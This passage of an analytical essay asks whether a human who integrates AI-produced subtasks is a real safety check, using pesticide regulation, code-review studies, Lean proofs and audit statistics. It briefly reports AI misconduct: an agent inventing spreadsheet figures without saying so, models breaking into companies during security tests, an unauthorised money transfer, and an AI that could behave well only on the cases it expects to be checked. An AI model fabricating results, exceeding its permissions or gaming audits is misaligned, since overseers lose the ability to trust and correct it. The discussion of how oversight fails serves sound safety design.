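Deterrence depends on the penalty. Suppose a manufacturer considers slipping a misleading study into the evidence, and the official catches such studies 13.6 per cent of the time. The risk outweighs the reward only if the penalty is more than about 6.4 times the gain (0.864 ÷ 0.136). At the 5 per cent detection rate that testers managed late in a session, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain. Losing a licence might be a large enough penalty. An AI model has no licence to lose, so being caught deters it only if its training has made it avoid what overseers catch, and that training might also teach it to hide what it does.

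A weak check works better against repeated misconduct than against a single attempt. If each of ten attempts has an independent 13.6 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that someone catches at least one is about 77 per cent, and one discovery can start an investigation. A later discovery doesn't help if the first attempt does irreversible damage.

A person who integrates in name only can still be useful by slowing the AI down, which limits how much it can do before anyone notices a problem. But a fixed waiting period would do the same without a reviewer, and neither helps unless somebody uses the time to check the work. People also tend to remove delays. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

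Bainbridge noted that plants often had operators keep a log to make them pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A signature shows who approved an assessment and when, but software can record that too. The official adds information by writing down which original studies they opened, what they changed and why. Investigators could then work out whether the fault was in the evidence or in how the official combined it.

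A weak check is therefore often worth adding to stronger ones, especially when harm is reversible and misconduct would be repeated. It becomes dangerous when an office uses it to justify dropping the stronger checks.

### Measuring the person's influence

Planting errors is the most direct test in everyday work, as it would be in an experiment. The office inserts known mistakes into the AI's results, counts how many the official catches, and removes the rest before anyone acts on them. The mistakes should include omissions, such as leaving out every study of a breakdown product, as well as misread doses.

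Small tests give only rough estimates. An official who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate between about 27 and 73 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that an official catches at least 90 per cent of errors of that kind, the office would need to see the official catch 29 planted errors in a row. The office also has to keep planted errors rare. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate makes operators distrust it, and people who expect frequent mistakes will probably catch more of them than they would on an ordinary day.

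Override rates take less work to collect but are easier to misread. Imagine two officials who each review 400 AI findings, of which 20 are wrong, and who each change 20, an override rate of 5 per cent. One corrects 16 of the wrong findings and needlessly changes four good ones. The other corrects one wrong finding and needlessly changes 19 good ones, which is about what random changes would achieve. The office needs to know how often each official overrides the AI when it is wrong and how often when it is right, and can find out by having independent experts check a random sample.

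A third measure is to ask for the official's judgement before showing the AI's. For numerical estimates, the office can then calculate how far the official moved:

$$w=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

If the official first thinks a pesticide will kill 30 per cent of nearby bees, the AI's estimate is 10 per cent and the official's final figure is 15 per cent, then $w$ is 0.75 because the official has moved three-quarters of the way to the AI's estimate. That is reasonable if the AI is usually right. If $w$ stays near 0.75 in cases where the AI is badly wrong, the official isn't much of a check.

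The first judgement can be a number or a list of questions. Before opening the AI's summary, the official could write down what a good assessment must cover, such as children, breakdown products and independent laboratories. Comparing that list with the final report shows whether the official added anything the AI left out.

The office has to make sure that the official forms a judgement before seeing the AI's results. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment, 35 per cent of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after stricter warnings. The simplest safeguard is to withhold the AI's results until the official has submitted an answer.

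None of these measures shows whether the official has the power to act, so the office should also track what happens to objections. If officials find serious errors in ten assessments and managers publish nine of those assessments unchanged, training officials to spot more errors won't make the assessments much safer.

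## What does human integration cost in time and quality?

The faster AI does its subtasks, the larger the share of the total time that human integration takes. Suppose a pesticide assessment used to take 100 working days, 20 of them spent on integration. If AI does the other 80 days of work 100 times faster, that work takes less than a day. The whole assessment still takes about 21 days, and even faster AI couldn't bring it below 20.

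### The speed limit

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If integration takes a share $s$ of the original time and AI does the rest $k$ times faster, the total speed-up is

$$S=\frac{1}{s+\frac{1-s}{k}}$$

In the pesticide example, $s$ is 0.2 and $k$ is 100, which gives a speed-up of 4.8. As $k$ grows, the speed-up approaches $1/s$, so it can never exceed 5.

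| Share of original time spent on integration | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once AI is 100 times faster, making it another ten times faster raises the pesticide office's overall speed-up only from 4.8 times to 5.0 times. Halving integration time instead raises it to 9.3 times. The office therefore has a strong incentive to shorten integration, and the easiest way is to integrate less carefully.

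The limit also applies when the office has a queue of assessments. AI can start the next one while the official integrates the previous one, but an official who needs 20 days to integrate each assessment can finish only five in 100 days. A second official would double that to ten, although each assessment would still take about 21 days.

The formula assumes that integration takes as long as it did before. But when AI work is cheap, an office will probably ask for more of it, such as extra studies, statistical models and drafts. If this makes integration take $r$ times as long, the speed-up becomes

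$$S=\frac{1}{rs+\frac{1-s}{k}}$$

In the pesticide example, doubling the integration time cuts the speed-up from 4.8 to 2.5, and tripling it cuts the speed-up to 1.6. If integration takes five times as long, the assessment takes slightly longer than it did without AI. The extra material may still make the assessment better, but the office no longer saves time.

The work of integration can also grow faster than the amount of material. Doubling the number of studies from 400 to 800 roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict or overlap, from 79,800 to 319,600, although nobody compares every pair.

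### Handing over a step or a whole task

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 professionals with four AI agent systems on 16 office tasks, such as analysing data, writing reports and designing web pages. The agents took 88.3 per cent less time on tasks that both completed, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower. One agent couldn't read the figures in some scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so.

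The professionals could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of them used AI. Those who gave it a single step worked 24.3 per cent faster than people without AI, while those who gave it the whole task worked 17.7 per cent slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result. This supports giving AI bounded steps, but apparently only about nine people used AI for steps and three for whole tasks. Wang and colleagues also think that people who hand over whole tasks tend to be less skilled at them, which would explain some of the difference.

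The researchers then divided a data-analysis task that one agent had failed because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent produced a correct analysis 68.7 per cent faster than a person working alone. This is a single example, and the person did a subtask rather than integrating the results. The models are also old, and people would probably spend less time correcting today's agents, which would make handing over a whole task more attractive.

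### When AI writes most of the code

Software companies offer larger samples. Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they are added to the shared code. Reviewing a pull request resembles integration because the reviewer has to judge how the change fits with the rest of the code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written.

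| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company met its target, but the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. If the shares in the table cover the same period as this growth, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 0.32 ÷ 0.11).

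AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours from start to finish before volume rose, 114 hours at the peak, and about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes bypassed careful human review.

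Quality didn't visibly decline. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and authors weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are some evidence that the company lost little by reviewing less. However, He and colleagues note that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The company may also have used AI for safer changes, and faults caused by interactions between changes could take longer to appear than the 7 to 14 days in which the researchers looked for bug fixes.

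Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those who had reviewed code before AI-assisted programming, 56 per cent found it harder to keep up than before, and 22 per cent found it easier. Forty-seven per cent of respondents said that, more often than before, their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, and 19 per cent said this happened less often.

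The same survey suggests that AI is moving people towards integration. In it, 71 per cent agreed that their reviews now focused more on things like design and intent, while 14 per cent disagreed. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the immediate problem but would have broken the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after accepting the fix. Reviewers need to know the whole product to spot such a fault, but they said they had less time to learn it as the code changed faster.

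AI reviewers help individual developers but don't clearly relieve the overload. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78 per cent said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 per cent said it had made them faster. But people who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because the busiest reviewers were most likely to use it. Only about 9 per cent of those invited responded, so the survey may overrepresent developers with strong views about review.

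Replacing people altogether has less support. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that 45.2 per cent were merged when only AI reviewed them, compared with 68.4 per cent when only people did. People may have chosen to review the more promising changes, so the difference doesn't prove that their reviews were better. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84 per cent of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded human participation, though some people may have read them without commenting.

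### Why the remaining human step gains value

Economists have a reason to expect that human integration will become more valuable as AI takes over the subtasks. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model work in which the quality of the final product depends on multiplying the quality of its tasks:

$$Q=q_1\times q_2\times\dots\times q_n$$

The economist Michael Kremer introduced this kind of model in 1993. It is named after the O-ring, a small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. One task done very badly can ruin the product, however well the others are done.

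Suppose an assessment has five tasks, each with a quality of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its final quality is these five values multiplied together, or 0.59. If AI raises the four tasks other than integration to 0.99, the final quality rises to 0.86. Improving integration from 0.9 to 0.95 would have added 0.033 to the final quality before the change, but now adds 0.048. The gain is almost 50% larger because faults in the other tasks now reduce it less.

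The model also has a "focus" mechanism. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Partial automation can therefore raise workers' incomes. It would also improve safety, since the pesticide official could use the saved weeks to look for missing evidence.

The code-review results show how an organisation can lose this benefit. The company studied by He and colleagues used the time saved on writing code to produce more changes, and each reviewer got more work instead of more time per change. An office that wants better integration has to limit each integrator's workload.

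Higher value doesn't guarantee that people will keep the job either. In the example, replacing a human integrator of quality 0.9 with an AI of quality 0.95 also adds 0.048, so the office has more reason to automate integration than before. Gans and Goldfarb point out more generally that automating one task changes the return from automating others, and that firms may need to automate several at once.

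*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives a related reason why firms might remove people from the middle of a process. In its data, the steps that AI carries out tend to occur next to one another, and jobs in which the steps suited to AI are scattered use it less. One likely reason is that each handover takes time. If a person needs 30 minutes to check results and write new instructions, four handovers take two hours. A firm may therefore let AI do a middle step that a person would do better. Involving the person only at the end takes the least time, but by then it may be too late to change the question.

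### Verification as the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect people's capacity to check AI work to limit economic growth. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as AI improves, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because verification depends on human attention and expertise. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

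Firms then have a reason to use unchecked work. Suppose checking an AI assessment costs $10,000 and prevents an average of $50,000 in harm, of which $5,000 would fall on the firm. Society gains from the check, but the firm saves money by skipping it. Catalini and colleagues call the hidden harm that such firms pass on to others a "Trojan Horse externality". They warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which output keeps growing but much of its apparent value isn't real, and recommend expanding the capacity to check work along with the capacity to produce it.

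The code-review studies fit the first part of this account well, since AI output grew much faster than careful human review. The claim that verification has to depend on people is less certain. Computers can check some work completely, including formal mathematical proofs, and AI can check more of the rest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, estimates that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Such a review would still have missed the other two-thirds, and the account will probably remain most useful for work that has no easy test, such as deciding whether 400 studies have missed something important.

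### The pressure to remove people

Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs, which answer questions but leave all action to people, will lose out to AIs that act. A map program that suggests a route to a driver is a tool AI. Limiting AI to narrow subtasks is stricter in one way, because a tool AI may answer the whole question, so the argument should apply to that limit at least as strongly.

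Part of the argument against human integration is economic: people usually want the result more than good advice about how to get it, and waiting for a person delays that result. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, automating everything else can at most double its speed. People may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, people once improved their team's play a great deal by choosing among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

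The other part, about intelligence, is that an AI that can act learns more than one that only gets what people give it, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think. Gwern adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so it should do at least as well as a tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when to refrain, which the Claude models that broke into real companies during security tests had not. A performance comparison that ignores such harm is incomplete.

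Current practice mostly supports the economic argument. Anthropic says that human code review became a new bottleneck as its engineers began merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it thinks this figure overstates the gain in productivity. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that AI did most of the task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the results. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code.

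Anthropic says people still have a large advantage over AI in choosing goals and deciding which results to trust, although its tests suggest that this advantage is shrinking. It asked models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction. An AI judge rated the suggestion of Anthropic's best model as of November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and that of its best model as of April 2026 64 per cent. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

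It is also easy to remove people from software work, because a team can usually undo a bad change within hours. Even there, guidelines from the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP require human review. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. That seems right, so an organisation can't count on keeping human integration just because it works well today.

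### When delay is worth paying for

Supporters of the proposal can reply that speed is the wrong measure when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose human integration adds 20 days to an assessment and each day costs $50,000, for a total of $1 million. If 1 per cent of AI assessments are seriously wrong and the official would stop a third of those, the delay prevents one serious error per 300 assessments. The delay is worth its cost if the average serious error does more than $300 million of harm. An error that the regulator could reverse in a few months would rarely do that much damage, but one that permanently contaminated a region's groundwater might.

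This depends on how well the official catches errors. If the official caught them at the 13.6 per cent rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the harm would have to exceed about $735 million. Waiting can also prolong harm. If farmers are already using a harmful pesticide, each day spent on the assessment extends the exposure.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a delay that depends on whether people understand the work. An independent auditor would pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it, and hold back any release that depended on it, until they could. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything. Auditing a sample would take much less work than checking everything, and would reduce the incentive to generate more work than people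 can follow. Nobody has yet shown that such audits reduce serious errors. A team could also understand its own work and still overlook how it interacts with another team's.

An organisation that adopts such a delay alone may lose business to faster rivals, but a rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage. If contractors for every pesticide regulator had to spend 20 days on integration, none could win work by spending two. Such a rule could also deal with the harm Catalini and colleagues describe, because firms could no longer save money by passing unchecked risks to others. Everybody would still bear the delay, including farmers who would wait longer for a safer product.

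Anthropic similarly says it would expect to slow down or pause AI development if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that a pause by one company would mainly change which company was ahead. Verification is the difficult part because developers can hide model training much more easily than a country can hide a missile silo.

A rule requiring human integration would be hard to enforce. If it required only a signature, firms would compete by approving AI work faster. To prevent this, inspectors would have to test what the integrators understand or how many planted errors they catch, and apply the same standard to every competitor.

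## Which other divisions of work between people and AI could be safer?

Human integration is slow, and under pressure people can end up signing off on results without properly checking them. The main alternatives for stopping AI errors are to have a computer do the checking, change what people see, or have people check only part of the work.

### A computer checks the joined result

In some fields, a program can check both the parts and how they fit together. Proof assistants, such as Lean, are programs that do this for mathematical proofs. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language with exact definitions. The proof includes all the obvious steps that a proof for human readers would skip. A core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems already proved.

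Suppose a proof of theorem C relies on theorems A and B. Lean checks the proofs of A and B, and checks that C follows from them. If the proof of C needs A to be true of all numbers, but A covers only even numbers, Lean rejects the proof of C. A human integrator can easily miss this mistake because A and B are both correct.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Lean to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It took them 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents split it into smaller statements, checked one another's statements and proved them, while a researcher occasionally told them what to prioritise. They coordinated through a platform called Prove2Me.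 DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group that helped build the platform, describes it as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. Earlier attempts without the platform failed because the agents lost track of the project.

After Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, the team still had to check the whole proof. The platform had checked each proof separately, assuming that the statements it relied on were true, so it could have missed a circular argument in which two theorems each depend on the other. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems, then built them as a single project that would fail if anything remained unproved or if the proof used any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate human effort to formalise the theorem, also compiled the code and reported on his blog, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), that it passed.

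The agents made many mistakes. About an hour and a half before the end, one of them found that it had approved a false lemma. This could only waste time, since Lean wouldn't accept a proof of a false lemma. The proof's correctness therefore didn't depend on people, or even the agents, integrating the work well. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. A lead agent divided the work, starting from a list of 60 statements and some lemmas from the first proof. Lean doesn't check whether agents do something harmful while they write a proof, so Anthropic also kept them off the internet and checked every command before it ran.

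Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. He released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four conditions that the proof met:

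- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- Proof checkers accept every step.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists results from several independently written checkers that accepted the proof. Using more than one matters because a checker can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a flaw in Lean, since patched, that made a bogus proof appear valid. Such a flaw in Lean's own code needn't affect checkers that other people wrote separately.

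Computers can handle every condition except the first, which requires people who understand the subject. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation that Alpöge also proved. In two of the generalised statements, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" would include known exceptions and make the statement false, leaving no valid proof for Lean to accept. A slip that made a statement too weak would be more dangerous, because Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Still, experts can read twenty lines very carefully, which would be impossible with 17 million.

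Most decisions can't be checked this way because nobody can write down exactly what a correct answer would be. A regulator could use Lean to prove that a program adds up a child's pesticide exposure correctly. But Lean can't establish whether rats process a chemical as people do, or how much harm to bees is acceptable. If the regulator adopted answers to those questions as axioms, Lean would check only what followed from them.

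### People see the evidence but not the verdict

When people have to make the judgment, an office can still choose how much of the AI's work to show them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from AI answers. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict on the sentence's accuracy. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed.

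The AI was more accurate than people overall, but not on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower. It got 60.5 per cent of those right, while a majority vote of unaided people got 71.3 per cent. Jain and colleagues therefore gave these 280 to people and let the AI decide the rest.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People, judged individually | 75.1% |
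| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people deciding the 280 | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence deciding the 280 | 91.3% |

The researchers compared ten separate groups to find out which parts of the AI's output people should see. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the output. Only the group that saw the search results and selected quotations, without the reasoning or verdict, was significantly more accurate than the unaided group on the 280 sentences (73.3 per cent against 69.3).

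When the AI was right, people who saw its evidence but not its verdict were right 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for unaided people. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for unaided people, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 84 to 86 per cent of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Withholding the verdict seems to have kept most of the useful information while removing much of the temptation to follow the AI.

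The benefit may not last. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, they were right 82.7 per cent of the time across all the sentences without help. The evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made them less accurate. Practice could also explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent, since people from previous rounds could take part again. Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues found little or no gain from similar ways of dividing questions, so the method probably needs an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

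As a safety check, this design leaves more than half of the AI's errors unreviewed. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people judged. The other 125 or so were in sentences where the AI was confident, so nobody had a chance to correct them. An office could avoid this by having people judge every case, but that would take much more work and might lower accuracy.

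The pesticide official could use the same idea and stay within the proposal. The AI would supply tables and quotations from the 400 studies, and the official would reach a conclusion before seeing any of the AI's conclusions. This wouldn't help with evidence that the AI failed to find.

### Specialists rule out answers in their own fields

Some questions cover too many fields for one person to judge the answer. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say confidently that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial knowledge to measure how often an AI is right. The AI answers the whole question, and people divide only the work of checking the answer.

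Suppose an office asks an AI why each of many bee colonies died, and the possible causes are a pesticide, mites, a virus and starvation. The office has one specialist for each cause. For each colony, it picks a specialist at random and asks whether their cause was responsible. If the specialist says yes, the office knows the right answer; otherwise it rules out that cause and records whether the AI had chosen it.

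Let $K$ be the number of possible answers and $\hat q$ the share of the "no" cases in which the AI avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. The estimate of the AI's accuracy is

$$\hat A=(K-1)\,\hat q-(K-2)$$

If the AI avoids the excluded cause 95 per cent of the time, its estimated accuracy is 85 per cent (3 × 0.95 − 2). When the AI is wrong, the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the three wrong causes, so only a third of the AI's errors are visible. A visible error rate of 5 per cent therefore implies a true rate of 15 per cent.

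Each "no" contains less information than a full answer, so the office needs $1+(K-2)/A$ times as many to reach the same precision, where $K$ is the number of options and $A$ is the AI's true accuracy. That is about 3.4 times as many with four options and 85 per cent accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20 per cent accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. On medical exam questions, three samples of 300 rejections gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7 per cent, the same as the full answer key. On a broader set of academic questions, the average estimate was 77 per cent, against 78 from the full key, but the three estimates had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining rejections with some full answers gave steadier results. The researchers also used scores based on rejections to guide an automatic search for better ways to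 organise AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones.

The researchers simulated the specialists by generating rejections from answer keys, so these specialists never made a mistake. The formula would multiply real specialists' mistakes. If those mistakes raised the visible error rate by 1 percentage point, the estimated accuracy would fall by 3 points with four options and by 15 points with 16.

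The method is better at measuring an AI than at stopping its individual errors. With four possible causes, a randomly chosen specialist exposes half of the AI's wrong answers, either by rejecting the cause it chose or by confirming the real one. An office could stop more errors by always asking the specialist in the field the AI chose, but it would lose the random choice that the formula depends on.

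The method also works only if the list of possible answers is complete and exactly one of them is right. If mites weakened a colony and a pesticide then killed it, each specialist might reasonably say that their cause wasn't responsible. Dividing the checking by field therefore works badly for problems caused by interactions between fields, which are often the ones an integrator most needs to notice.

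### AI does the work and people audit a sample

An organisation could also let AI divide the task, do the parts and combine the results, then have people examine a random sample. This takes much less human work than having a person integrate everything, but finding rare faults requires large samples.

Suppose an AI decides 100,000 routine applications a year to change pesticide labels, and 1 in 1,000 of its decisions has a serious fault. If $f$ is the share of decisions with the fault and $d$ is the chance that an auditor recognises it, the sample size $n$ needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case is

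$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-fd)}$$

This is roughly 3 divided by $fd$. An auditor who recognises every fault needs to examine 2,995 decisions, and one who recognises a third of them needs to examine three times as many. Unaided raters corrected about a third of a strong model's errors.

| Share of decisions with the fault | Sample if auditors recognise every fault | Sample if auditors recognise a third |
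|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 898 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8,986 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 89,871 |

A sample of 2,995 would contain only about 3 of the year's 100 faulty decisions. The other 97 or so would stand unless the office used what it learned to find and reverse them. Audits therefore suit decisions that an office makes often and can undo. They come too late for irreversible decisions, such as releasing an organism into the wild.

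Auditing a small share of the work leaves more time for each case. An office that audits 2,995 of its 100,000 decisions can spend 33 times as long on each as it could if the same staff reviewed them all. Auditors could use that time to make each decision themselves before seeing the AI's answer, which should reduce over-reliance on the AI.

A simple random sample can miss a fault that affects only one small group, such as fungicides for a rare crop. To catch such faults, the office can sample each group separately and take more from groups where mistakes would do the most harm. The AI shouldn't choose the sample or be able to predict it, because if it knew which cases would be checked, it could behave well only on those.

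### People set the goal, the limits and the stopping points

For long projects, people could decide what the AI should achieve, what it may use and when it must stop, then let it plan the work and combine the results. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out a framework for this kind of delegation, as well as for delegation between AI systems and from AI to people.

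One of its main rules is "contract-first decomposition", under which nobody delegates a task without a precise way to verify the result. If the result would be too subjective, complex or expensive to verify, the AI has to split the task further until each piece can be verified with an available check, such as a software test or formal proof.

The framework also limits what an agent can access. In high-stakes work, an agent would get access only for as long as a task needed it, sometimes only after a person approved it. An agent that passed on part of its task could pass on only the permissions that part required. If monitoring detected suspicious behaviour, the system would cancel permissions all the way down the chain of delegation.

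The system could reassign a failed task automatically if the effects were reversible, but would have to stop or call a person if a critical failure was irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. At these points, an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything later agents do or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. An AI can't pay damages, so in practice a company or insurer would have to back the first option.

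To keep people from approving requests out of habit, Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting low-risk work proceed without interruption and requiring people to justify their decisions when uncertainty or stakes are high. Like Bainbridge, they also suggest having people occasionally do work that could be automated, to preserve their skills.

In the pesticide office, the official could specify the harms to consider, forbid contact with manufacturers and require the AI to stop before excluding any study. The AI would plan the assessment and write a draft. The official would make fewer decisions than an integrator does, but each could be important enough to deserve careful attention.

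An AI that stops only when it is uncertain may continue through its most serious mistakes, as GPT-5-mini did with the unauthorised money transfer. It is safer to require the AI to stop before actions that anyone can recognise, such as deleting data, spending money or publishing a result. The technical system should also block those actions until a person approves them.

The framework is a design, and its creators report no experiment on whether it prevents errors. Its rule about verification may also be impossible to follow for some of the most important work. For example, the question of how much harm to bees is acceptable can't be split into pieces that a test can settle. Even where every piece can be verified, someone still has to check how the pieces combine.

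### How the arrangements compare

The table compares the proposal and its alternatives on the conditions for a real safety check. It omits training methods such as MONA and prover-estimator debate because they change the AI itself, and an office could use the resulting model in any of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does every consequential result pass the check? | Can the checker tell good from bad? | Can the checker change the outcome? | Suitable tasks |
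|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal | Yes, if nobody uses the results before integration | Partly, since omissions and overlap are hard to see | Only if the institution lets the integrator refuse or delay | Work with separable parts and a disputed conclusion |
| Computer-checked integration | Yes | Yes, if people have checked the formal statement | Yes, because a faulty proof fails | Mathematics, and software with an exact specification |
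| Evidence without a verdict | Only if people judge every case | Better than with the verdict, but not if the AI missed key evidence | Yes, where the person's judgement is final | Factual claims with sources that people can read |
| Specialists rule out answers | No, if each case goes to one random specialist | Probably, within their own field | Only if the office acts on rejections | Diagnosis, and other questions with a fixed list of answers |
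| Sampling audits | No | Often, because each case gets more time | Mostly for later decisions | Frequent, similar and reversible decisions |
| People set goals and stopping points | Only where the work reaches a stopping point | Depends on how easy the work is to verify | Yes, where permissions enforce the stop | Long projects with clear tests and few irreversible steps |

An office can use different arrangements for different parts of an assessment. The pesticide office could use a verified program to add up exposures and have the official read the evidence on bees without seeing the AI's verdict. It could leave routine label changes to AI and audit a sample of them. Someone would still need to weigh the harm to bees against the benefit to grain when deciding whether to renew the approval, and none of the alternatives provides a way to test whether that judgment is right.
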